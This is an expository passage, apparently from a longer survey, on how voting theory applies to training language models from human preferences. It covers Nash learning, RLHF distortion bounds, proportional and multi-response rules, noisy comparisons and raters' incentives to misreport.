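With a heavy penalty, the policy stays close to the starting model and still writes C fairly often. B does best against that mixture, for the same reason that it wins the Borda count. A overtakes B only when τ falls below about 0.08 and C becomes rare. So the penalty, which developers usually choose for other reasons, partly determines whether Nash learning behaves more like Borda's rule or Condorcet's.

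### How the training works

Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Form an opponent by mixing the current policy with the starting model.
2. Estimate each response's chance of beating a response from this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability of each response by e^(ηw), where w is now this chance and η is the step size, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This is the new policy.

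In the village, with equal starting probabilities and a step size of 1, the chances in the first round are 50.7% for A, 66.3% for B and 33.0% for C. The new probabilities are 33.2%, 38.9% and 27.9%, so training moves towards B at first.

With suitably shrinking steps, the policy's divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds when τ is 0.1 and about 800,000 when τ is 0.01, so the guarantee is weakest for the light penalties that favour the majority winner. The guarantee applies to the latest policy. In many older methods, the latest policy can keep circling the equilibrium and only the average of all the policies so far converges, so using that average would mean storing a long series of large models.

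The proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every response separately. For real language models, Munos and colleagues use an approximation in which the current model and the opponent each write a response. After allowing for the penalty, training makes the current model's response more likely if the preference model gives it more than a 50% chance of winning, and less likely otherwise.

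### Results on summaries

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising online forum posts. They trained several models from the same starting point, including one with ordinary RLHF, and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judge their summaries in pairs. The results varied with the opponent (see table).

| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF model |
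|---|---|
| 0% (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% | 14.8% |

Every trained model beat the starting model at least 94% of the time. The model in the last row trained only against the starting model and lost badly to the RLHF model, so learning to beat a weak opponent evidently doesn't teach a model to beat a strong one.

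The best result, 59.8%, is encouraging but doesn't establish that Nash learning is better than RLHF. Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that, since the comparison also depends on the quality of the reward model and the preference model. They didn't tune each method's settings, and a language model's judgments may differ from people's.

Later methods also train a model against versions of itself. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, report that several of these, including SPPO and INPO, have performed well on large language models. Another, COMAL, has been proved to converge to an equilibrium in its latest policy. They also describe a version with several opponents, which did better than two-player Nash learning when the opponents were different models. The two-player equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the multi-opponent game when all the players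 are alike, so the advantage doesn't come from a better target.

### Do AI responses form cycles?

Nash learning's advantage over choosing the majority winner depends on how often preferences over responses form a cycle. If there were many raters and every ranking were equally likely, there would be no Condorcet winner 18% of the time with four responses and 49% of the time with ten. A language model can write far more than ten responses to a prompt, but many would be versions of the same few answers, and raters agree much more than this calculation assumes.

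The summarising experiment produced a cycle among three models. The RLHF model beat the self-play model in 51.1% of comparisons, the self-play model beat a model that averaged earlier policies in 51.2%, and the averaged model beat the RLHF model in 51.0%. Differences this small could be chance unless the judge compared roughly 10,000 pairs of summaries. The model trained against an opponent that gave the starting model a weight of 12.5% beat all 13 others, so there was still a Condorcet winner. These contests compared models over many prompts, with one judge, so we can learn little from them about how often people's preferences over answers to a single question form a cycle.

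### When 51% get everything

Without a penalty, Nash learning always produces A in the village, so the 49 people who want B never get it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this misrepresents a divided population and makes the result fragile. If two of the 51 people who prefer A switch to preferring B, the model goes from always writing A to always writing B.

A change of wording can have the same effect. Suppose someone rewrites B slightly, everyone likes the new version better than the old one, and two of A's supporters now prefer it to A. The rewritten B becomes the Condorcet winner and receives all the probability. Halpern and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact copies but can change when someone adds a near-copy, however close to the original.

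Elections are just as abrupt, but they fill one post at a time, while a language model may answer the same question thousands of times and could vary its answer. A defender of majority rule can reply that a majority still prefers A to any mixture of A and B. According to Halpern and colleagues, Nash learning also has a utility guarantee that no other rule using only anonymous comparisons can improve on.

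The penalty makes the result less extreme, but not proportional to each side's share of the population. If two responses start out equally likely and τ is 0.01, the model gives the response preferred by a 51% majority 73% of the time, and the response preferred by an 80% majority practically always.

### Sharing the probability out

Kim and colleagues want each group of people with the same favourite response to get that response with a probability close to the group's share of the population. They proved that no Condorcet consistent rule can guarantee every group even a small positive fraction of its proportional share. In the village, a Condorcet consistent rule gives A all the probability, so the 49% who favour B have no chance of getting it, which is less than any positive fraction of their share.

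If we don't require Condorcet consistency and we know everyone's favourite, we can achieve exact proportionality by picking a person at random and using their favourite. But pairwise comparisons don't always reveal how many people rank each response first. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every contest is a tie. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Any rule that uses only the pairwise results must therefore assign the same probabilities in all three cases. At least one response gets a probability of no more than a third, and that response could be the favourite of half the raters. So with three responses, no such rule can guarantee every group more than two thirds of its proportional share, and with *m* responses the limit is 2/*m*.

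Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of people who like each response best. Anyone whose favourite is A votes for A in every contest, so the share who like A best can't exceed A's lowest vote share in any contest. Their rule makes each response's probability proportional to its limit. In the village, the limits are 51% for A, 49% for B and 0 for C, which are also the probabilities because they sum to 100%.

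The rule is less exact when one option is a popular compromise. In the earlier example, 90 voters have nine different favourites and all rank J second. J's limit is 80/90 and each favourite's is 10/90, so J gets 47% of the probability and each favourite gets 5.9%, about half its proportional share. Someone who likes compromises may prefer this result to strict proportionality, which would give J nothing.

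Kim and colleagues add a setting, *s*, that lets developers choose between proportionality and majority rule. They multiply each response's limit, *u*, by e^(*su*) before rescaling. In the village, A gets 51% when *s* is 0, 56% when it is 10 and 88% when it is 100. As *s* grows without limit, the rule approaches minimax, which gives all the probability to the Condorcet winner when there is one.

With *s* at 0, the rule also limits what a group can gain by misreporting. Suppose 206 of 600 raters like A best, 194 like B best and 200 like C best, and each group splits evenly over the other two responses. A narrowly beats both of the others, so Nash learning always produces A. But if all 200 of C's supporters claim to prefer B to A, B leads A by 188 votes, A leads C by 6 and C leads B by 6. The maximal lottery then gives C a 94% chance. Under the proportional rule, the same lie raises C's chance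 only from 33% to 37%, and no lie could raise it above two thirds.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to name colours that 1,000 simulated raters liked, and compared it with one trained by direct preference optimisation, a variant of RLHF that uses no separate reward model. The last column shows the probability of choosing the worst-treated group's favourite, divided by that group's share of the population.

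| Task | Method | Win rate | Worst-treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional rule, *s* = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Colours | Proportional rule, *s* = 0 | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Colours | Proportional rule, *s* = 1 | 84.3% | 0.0003 |
| Colours | Direct preference optimisation | 85.7% | 0 |

For films, the win rate is against a film chosen at random, which ranks the films exactly as their Borda scores do, so RLHF was bound to do well. On average, a group could raise its favourite film's probability by 6.1 percentage points by misreporting under RLHF, but by only 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new rule with *s* at 1. The 1.2 points under Nash learning are far below the 94 in the example above, which needed a near-perfect tie.

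The colour results show that a proportional formula doesn't ensure a proportional language model. Even with *s* at 0, one group got less than a tenth of its share. In a third test, GPT-4.1 played groups of users with different tastes in style and expertise. Changing *s* moved the win rate by less than 1.5 percentage points and had a smaller effect on proportionality, partly because GPT-4.1 also had to guess which group each answer suited.

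### Showing each user several responses

In January 2026, Cai and Zheng proposed that the model write several responses and let the user pick one.

Asking a Nash-trained model for more responses doesn't achieve this. In the village, ten responses would be ten copies of A, and 49% of users would still prefer a rival model that writes B. With no penalty, extra responses add nothing whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

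Cai and Zheng's solution is a game with *k* + 1 players, where *k* is the number of responses the user will see. Each player writes one response, and its payoff is the chance that a random user prefers that response to all the others. Cai and Zheng prove that the game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy. If the model draws *k* responses from that policy, the chance that a random user likes one of them at least as much as a given rival response is at least *k*/(*k* + 1). That is 67% for two responses, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

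In the proof, all *k* + 1 players use the same policy, so each is equally likely to have written the user's favourite response and wins with a probability of at most 1/(*k* + 1). At equilibrium, no other policy would do better against the remaining *k* players, so a rival's response beats all *k* responses at most 1/(*k* + 1) of the time. No method can guarantee a lower rate in general, because if there are very many possible responses and every ranking is equally common, a response the model didn't show has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of beating all *k* that it did.

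Suppose 90% of users prefer A, 10% prefer B, and the model writes four responses. The equilibrium policy writes A 63% of the time and B 37%. The four responses include at least one A 98% of the time and at least one B 84% of the time, so nearly everyone can find what they want. B's share of responses is much larger than its share of supporters, but this does little harm to A's supporters because they need only one copy of A.

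The policy works badly for users who see only one response. In this example, 61% of them would get the answer they prefer, compared with 90% if the model always wrote A. Cai and Zheng also assume that users, or a program acting for them, can pick the best response. Few people want to read nine answers to every question, and a program may choose wrongly. Cai and Zheng haven't yet tested the method on language models. Games with more than two players are also harder to solve, although they prove convergence for a related two-player version.

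The guarantee also covers only whether each user finds a response they like. If 1% of users want instructions for a weapon and everyone else wants a refusal, the equilibrium policy for four responses writes the instructions 24% of the time, and at least one of the four contains them 67% of the time. The other 99% can pick the refusal, but they object to anyone getting the instructions. Developers would have to exclude such responses before the game starts.

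## How much of the utility sum comparisons can recover, 2025 to 2026

The villagers in the examples so far always pick the site they prefer. Real people are less consistent, especially when two options are worth nearly the same to them. A villager who slightly prefers A to B will sometimes pick B, while one who can't reach A will almost never pick A. The answers of a large group therefore contain some information about strength of preference that rankings leave out.

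### What hesitation reveals

Suppose each person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that they pick A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is their utility for A minus their utility for B, and β measures how sharply their choices follow their utilities. (This β is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty strength in RLHF.) When β is 5, people pick the option with the higher utility 99% of the time if the utilities differ by 1, but only 62% if they differ by 0.1.

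In Profile 1, each of the 51 picks A over B 62% of the time and each of the 49 less than 1% of the time, so B gets 68% of the answers. In Profile 2, the 51 pick A 99% of the time and the 49 pick it 27% of the time, so A gets 64%. The rankings are the same in both profiles, but the majority of noisy answers now favours the site with the larger utility sum in each. That site also beats C, so it is the Condorcet winner of the noisy answers.

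| β | Profile 1: B over A | Profile 2: A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| 5 | 67.9% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 55.1% | 51.9% |
| 50 | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| No noise | 49% | 51% |

This works because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences in utility. A person's chance of picking A then exceeds one half by about β/4 times the difference, so the average chance exceeds one half by about β/4 times the average difference. For large differences the curve flattens, because nobody can pick an option more than 100% of the time. When β is 5, each of the 49 in Profile 1 has ten times as much at stake as each of the 51 but moves the result only about four times as much. Once β passes about 39, even the 51 pick A almost every time, and A regains its majority.

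More noise makes the majority follow the sum more closely, but it takes more answers to identify the winner. If β is 0.1, B leads A by only 51.1% to 48.9% in Profile 1, and a council would need about 5,600 answers to have a 95% chance of finding the right winner. If β is 5, about 20 answers are enough.

As in the averaged model for self-driving cars, comparing utilities between people depends on assuming that everyone's answers are equally noisy. Someone with a β of 25, meaning less noisy answers, responds the same way as someone with a β of 5 who has five times as much at stake, so we can't tell from the answers whether a rater cares more or just answers more carefully.

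### A guarantee for Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues used this model to work out the distortion of the main training methods, meaning the worst-case ratio of the best achievable utility sum to the sum a method obtains. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

Their proof replaces the logistic curve with two straight lines. For any options X and Y, let avg(X) and avg(Y) be their average utilities. When β is 5, the share of answers that favour X over Y satisfies

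0.493 × avg(X) − 1.25 × avg(Y) ≤ share − ½ ≤ 1.25 × avg(X) − 0.493 × avg(Y).

We first derive the upper bound for one person. If they prefer X, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has a slope of β/4, or 1.25. If they prefer Y, the curve lies below the line joining its values at −1 and 0, which has a slope of 0.493. Utilities are never negative, so the bound holds in both cases if we multiply the utility of X by the larger slope and the utility of Y by the smaller one. The bound is linear in the person's utilities, so it still holds when we average over everyone. Swapping X and Y gives the lower bound.

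No alternative beats the Nash policy in pairwise preference, so it gets at least half the answers against the policy with the highest average utility. By the upper bound,

0 ≤ 1.25 × avg(Nash) − 0.493 × avg(best).

The best average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times the average utility under Nash learning. For any β, the limit is (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a β of about 4.6, which gives a limit of 2.34, is plausible because people would then pick their worst option over their best in 1% of comparisons between the two.

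The same proof works when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. Both players in the Nash game face the same restriction, so we can compare the Nash policy with the best policy that is no further from the starting model.

### The minority that comparisons can't find

No method can guarantee less than this limit if each person answers only one comparison and there are many options. Gölz and colleagues prove this using a case where a small minority cares a great deal about one option.

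Suppose 1,000 people are choosing among 100 sites. For 199 of them, site S has a utility of 1 and every other site has a utility of 0. For the other 801, S has a utility of 0 and every other site has a utility of 0.1. The utilities sum to 199 for S and 80.1 for each of the other sites, a ratio of 2.48. When β is 5, the 199 almost always pick S over another site and the 801 pick it 38% of the time, so S gets 50% of the answers against any other site, to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Answers also split evenly when the other sites are compared with each other.

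Every comparison therefore looks like a coin toss, and the data would look the same if any other site were the special one. Any method of choosing from these answers must give at least one site a chance of no more than 1%. If that site is S, the method averages little more than 80.1. Collecting more answers of this kind doesn't help. As the majority's utility gets smaller and the minority shrinks to keep the contests tied, the ratio approaches 2.53.

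Asking each person for several comparisons could reveal S, because the same people would keep choosing it. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any rule that gives an option at most a 1/*m* chance of being chosen when it loses to every other option, where *m* is the number of options. Nash learning and Borda's rule are both such rules. If the minority falls to 190 people, for example, S loses every contest by 49.5% to 50.5%, although its utility sum is still more than twice that of any other site. A utilitarian who could identify S would choose it, but S is the only site that a supporter of majority rule would exclude, because it loses to all the others.

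### RLHF's worst cases

Without a penalty, RLHF chooses the option with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most the square of Nash learning's and at least about β when β is large. When β is 5, their formulas put it between 3.48 and 6.42. Borda's worst case is therefore worse than Nash learning's, but not dramatically.

The penalty can make RLHF's worst case much worse. In one example, β is 10, and one person in 2,200 values response X at 1 and the other responses at 0. Everyone else values Z at 1, Y at 0.1 and X at 0. X beats Z about 5 times in 10,000, because X's few supporters almost always pick it, while Y beats Z only 3.5 times in 10,000. If Z appears several thousand times as often as X or Y in the data, these rare wins over Z determine the scores, and the reward model scores X above Y.

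This does no harm if the model can write Z, which has the highest score. But if the starting model almost never writes Z and the penalty prevents that from changing, training shifts the model from Y to X, even though Y's average utility is about 220 times as large. In constructions like this one, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it compares X and Y directly, and 73% of answers favour Y.

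The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and the ones the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether exponential distortion can occur when the two match, and for that case they have only the lower bound of about β. They also show that RLHF's distortion may have no limit if developers choose which responses to pair instead of drawing each one independently.

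They point out that this matters for Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site ranked models with the same Bradley-Terry fit and deliberately showed new and highly ranked models more often. The top-ranked model could therefore be less useful to an average user than a lower-ranked one, though the proof doesn't show that this has happened.

### Noisy rankings favour different rules

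In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (February 2026), Alipour and Goyal studied elections in which noisy voters rank all the options. They used the Plackett-Luce model, in which a voter picks an option as first choice with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's utility. The voter then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The probability that a voter ranks one option above another is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

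They lowered the limit on Borda's distortion to β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), exactly twice the limit for Nash learning, and proved the same limit for Copeland's rule. The table compares the results for β = 5 with the earlier results for noiseless rankings, which assume each voter's utilities add up to 1.

| Rule | Noiseless rankings, *m* options | Noisy answers, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning (maximal lotteries) | no limit | 2.53 |
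| Borda | no limit | between 3.48 and 5.07 |
| Copeland | no limit | between 2.53 and 5.07 |
| Plurality | order *m*² | at least about 73 with 150 or more options |

In the example that made Borda's and Condorcet's rules look so bad, 90 voters with nine different favourites all ranked the worthless J second. The example no longer works when voters' answers are noisy. If the other options are also worth nothing to a voter, that voter has no reason to consistently rank J second. When β is 5, each favourite gets 55% of the answers against J, because its ten supporters nearly always pick it and the other 80 voters choose at random.

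Plurality voting does badly because supporters of similar options still split their votes. Choosing a random voter's first choice is worse, since its distortion grows in proportion to the number of options. So a voting rule that few people would recommend no longer beats Borda's and Copeland's. Alipour and Goyal see this as evidence that the earlier results came from unrealistic assumptions about voters, and their explanation is convincing for cases like J. However, the noisy model, unlike the noiseless one, also assumes that everyone has the same β.

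Copeland's rule can have up to twice the distortion of maximal lotteries. Both always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, so the difference comes from majority cycles. If an option beats every other in the noisy answers, it beats the one with the largest utility sum, and the short proof for Nash learning then shows that the ratio is at most 2.53, whatever rule chose the option. In a cycle, Copeland's winner may lose to the option with the largest sum, and only a maximal lottery is sure to win at least half of its comparisons with any rival on average. Alipour and Goyal also show that when β is large, no deterministic rule that uses only pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision can achieve distortion below about 5β/8, whereas maximal lotteries achieve about β/2.

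By these results, a utilitarian who has only anonymous pairwise answers and wants the best worst-case guarantee should use a Condorcet consistent method, although utilitarians usually take the other side of the dispute. But the guarantee is weak. When β is 5, it ensures only 39% of the best possible sum, so in Profile 1 it would allow the council to choose A, whose sum is 54% of B's.

Nash learning has the best guarantee, but it doesn't always find the largest sum, and it may not usually do better than Borda's rule. In Profile 1 with a β of 50, for instance, A beats B with 50.7% of the answers, so Nash learning chooses A, while Borda's rule chooses B, which has the larger sum. To find out which does better in practice, we would have to compare them on data where we know people's utilities, because the proofs cover only the worst case.

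### When the majority matches the sum

Aouad and colleagues looked for conditions under which comparisons do reveal which option has the largest sum. Their sign estimator fits a reward model by maximizing the number of comparisons its scores predict correctly, whereas the usual method also takes into account how confident each prediction is. If each response can have any score and every pair comes up equally often, this amounts to finding the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Young reconstructed the same method from Condorcet's *Essai*, and it ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

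The method recovers the order of the utility sums if people's differences from the average are symmetric. For each person whose preference for X over Y is stronger than average by some amount, there must be another whose preference is weaker by the same amount. If the average preference is zero, the two people's answers then cancel out, and the group splits 50 to 50. If the average favours X, everyone's chance of picking X is higher than in that case, so X gets a majority. (The proof needs this symmetry for differences between responses, which is slightly more than the assumption printed in the paper.)

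Two groups of equal size always meet this condition, however much each has at stake, because they lie equally far from the average on opposite sides. The village's two groups are nearly equal, at 51 to 49, which is why noise corrects the majority so well in Profile 1. The condition fails when a small group has far more at stake than everyone else. In the earlier example, 70% of users gain 1 from a response and 30% lose 4. That response gets 51.7% of the answers when β is 1, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as RLHF.

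Aouad and colleagues also describe how the usual method weighs people when each response is a list of numbers and the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's preferences, with more weight on people whose answers vary more. Under the paper's formula, as a person's preferences grow stronger, their weight shrinks roughly in proportion, so their influence levels off but doesn't disappear. Aouad and colleagues conclude that training ignores people with extremely strong preferences, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports.

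To test the sign estimator, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer as 200 people, using summaries of those people's replies to about 500 survey questions. The simulated people compared 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 63 degrees under the usual method and 41 degrees under the sign estimator. An angle of 90 degrees would mean no relation. The sign estimator also reduced the share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average, from about 13% to just under 8%.

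The researchers hadn't made the simulated people's preferences symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its main assumption. It also did better than an algorithm that sorted people into two, three or five groups, even though that algorithm was given information about which answers came from the same person. But one language model played all 200 people, and real people may differ from each other in ways that suit the method less. The method also improves slowly, since halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Its loss is hard to minimise because the number of correct predictions changes in jumps, so the researchers trained on a smooth approximation.

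### Asking each person more

Gölz and colleagues ask whether a little extra information could overcome their limit. In the example with 100 sites, two questions per person are enough to reveal S. Suppose each person compares S with two other sites, and the noise in their two answers is independent. About 31% pick S both times, because the minority nearly always do, compared with 25% for any other site.

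Asking people to pick the best of three sites also reveals S, even if each person answers only once. Under the Plackett-Luce model, S wins 38% of its contests against two other sites, while each site in a contest among three ordinary sites wins a third of the time. Adding a third option makes the majority much less likely to pick S but hardly affects the minority. Pairwise comparisons don't show this difference because the two effects cancel exactly.

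*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) works out more generally what each kind of question can reveal. In its model, each response is a point in space, each person has a direction, and a response's utility to a person depends on how far it lies in that direction. If researchers can ask about any difference between responses and people answer without noise, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

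This result doesn't contradict Gölz and colleagues, because it assumes that everyone's direction has the same length. That means everyone cares equally strongly overall, so someone who hardly cares about one question must care more about others. Like relative utilitarianism, this assumption fixes in advance how one person's utility compares with another's. The result also relies on asking about everything that might matter to people. A developer can come close to that with a wide range of prompts, but a council choosing a pool site probably can't.

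One comparison per person doesn't reveal how unequal the results are. Suppose half of one population like detailed answers, half dislike them just as much, and nobody cares about politeness. In a second population, half like politeness, half dislike it just as much, and nobody cares about detail. Any single comparison splits both populations 50 to 50, except where people are indifferent. But making an answer more detailed helps half of the first population and harms the other half, while it doesn't affect the second population.

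Researchers can tell the two populations apart by asking each person to make two comparisons. The first is between a standard answer and one that is more detailed and more polite, and the second is between the standard answer and one that is more detailed but less polite. People in the first population prefer the standard answer in both comparisons or in neither, while people in the second prefer it in exactly one. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, as long as researchers know which choices came from the same person. A developer could then choose responses that have a high average utility after subtracting a penalty for inequality, such as a multiple of the standard deviation.

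A single graded question also recovers the whole distribution, if people say which response they prefer and whether they prefer it strongly. Many datasets already include such ratings. However, this requires everyone to mean the same thing by "strongly", a problem that also affected grading candidates in elections.

Response times could provide similar evidence without an extra question. Standard psychological models of choice predict that people decide more quickly when one option is much better for them. In Profile 1, the 49 would reject A quickly, while the 51 would take longer to choose between A and B. But people differ in how fast they read and how carefully they answer, so developers would need to adjust for each person's usual speed before treating a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference.

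### Raters who exaggerate

Noisy answers measure strength of preference only if people answer less consistently when their preferences are weaker. In Profile 1 with a β of 5, the 51 who prefer A lose because they pick B 38% of the time. If they agree always to pick A over B, A's share rises from 32% to 51.3%, and A wins. If everyone always picks the option they prefer, the result is an ordinary majority vote, as it was when everyone exaggerated their scores. This takes no skill, because a rater only has to be consistent.

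In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues studied which training methods give people no reason to misreport. Like Ge and colleagues, they assume that utilities depend linearly on features of the responses, but they let some people care more strongly overall than others. They describe a model by its impact, a list of numbers for how much of each feature its choices add on average, compared with choosing at random. Each person's benefit is then a weighted sum of those numbers, so finding the largest utility sum is a standard linear optimisation problem.

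Some methods that reward honesty hold a separate vote on every question the model will face. Each person's preferences count only as a vote for one response or the other, so people gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Examples are taking a majority vote and choosing a random person and answering as they would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the random-person method on average, without a separate model for each person.

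RLHF is close to that second method. If people ask the model the same kinds of questions that raters saw, and it chooses responses with the probabilities given by its fitted reward, the average effect on everyone is the same as if it copied a randomly chosen rater each time. Raters who answer without noise then have no reason to lie. This applies only if the model reproduces those probabilities. If developers train it to favour the highest scores more strongly, its behaviour moves towards a Borda count, which people can manipulate.

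Copying random raters can produce a very poor utility sum. Suppose 90 people each gain 0.1 if the model gives response X instead of Y, and ten people each lose 2. The gains from X total 9 and the losses 20, but the model gives X 90% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit on how much worse this method's sum can be than the best possible one. The method fails here because it ignores the strength of people's preferences, which also protects it from exaggeration.

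They also describe the Median-of-MLEs, an approach by Thomas Kleine Buening and others that combines models fitted to different raters by taking a median. Raters have little to gain by misreporting, but as with the pool's entry fee, the result may not have the largest utility sum.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their methods to human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and language model responses. Copying random people lost only a limited share of the highest possible sum of utilities, because none of the four datasets had a small group with strong preferences opposing a large group with weak ones. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered, not about which option was better.

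That is some evidence that the worst cases are uncommon. But the researchers estimated the strength of each person's preferences from their choices, so they may have mistaken consistency for strong feeling. They also didn't include Nash learning, so the results don't show whether its better guarantee leads to a larger utility sum in practice.

In data on language models from 2,387 people, some people did worse than they would have if the model had chosen responses at random. This happened under RLHF, under copying random people, and even under the policy with the largest utility sum. Maximising the sum subject to a minimum benefit for each person could prevent this. It has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The average benefit fell as the minimum rose, mostly because of protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted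 with nearly everyone else's.
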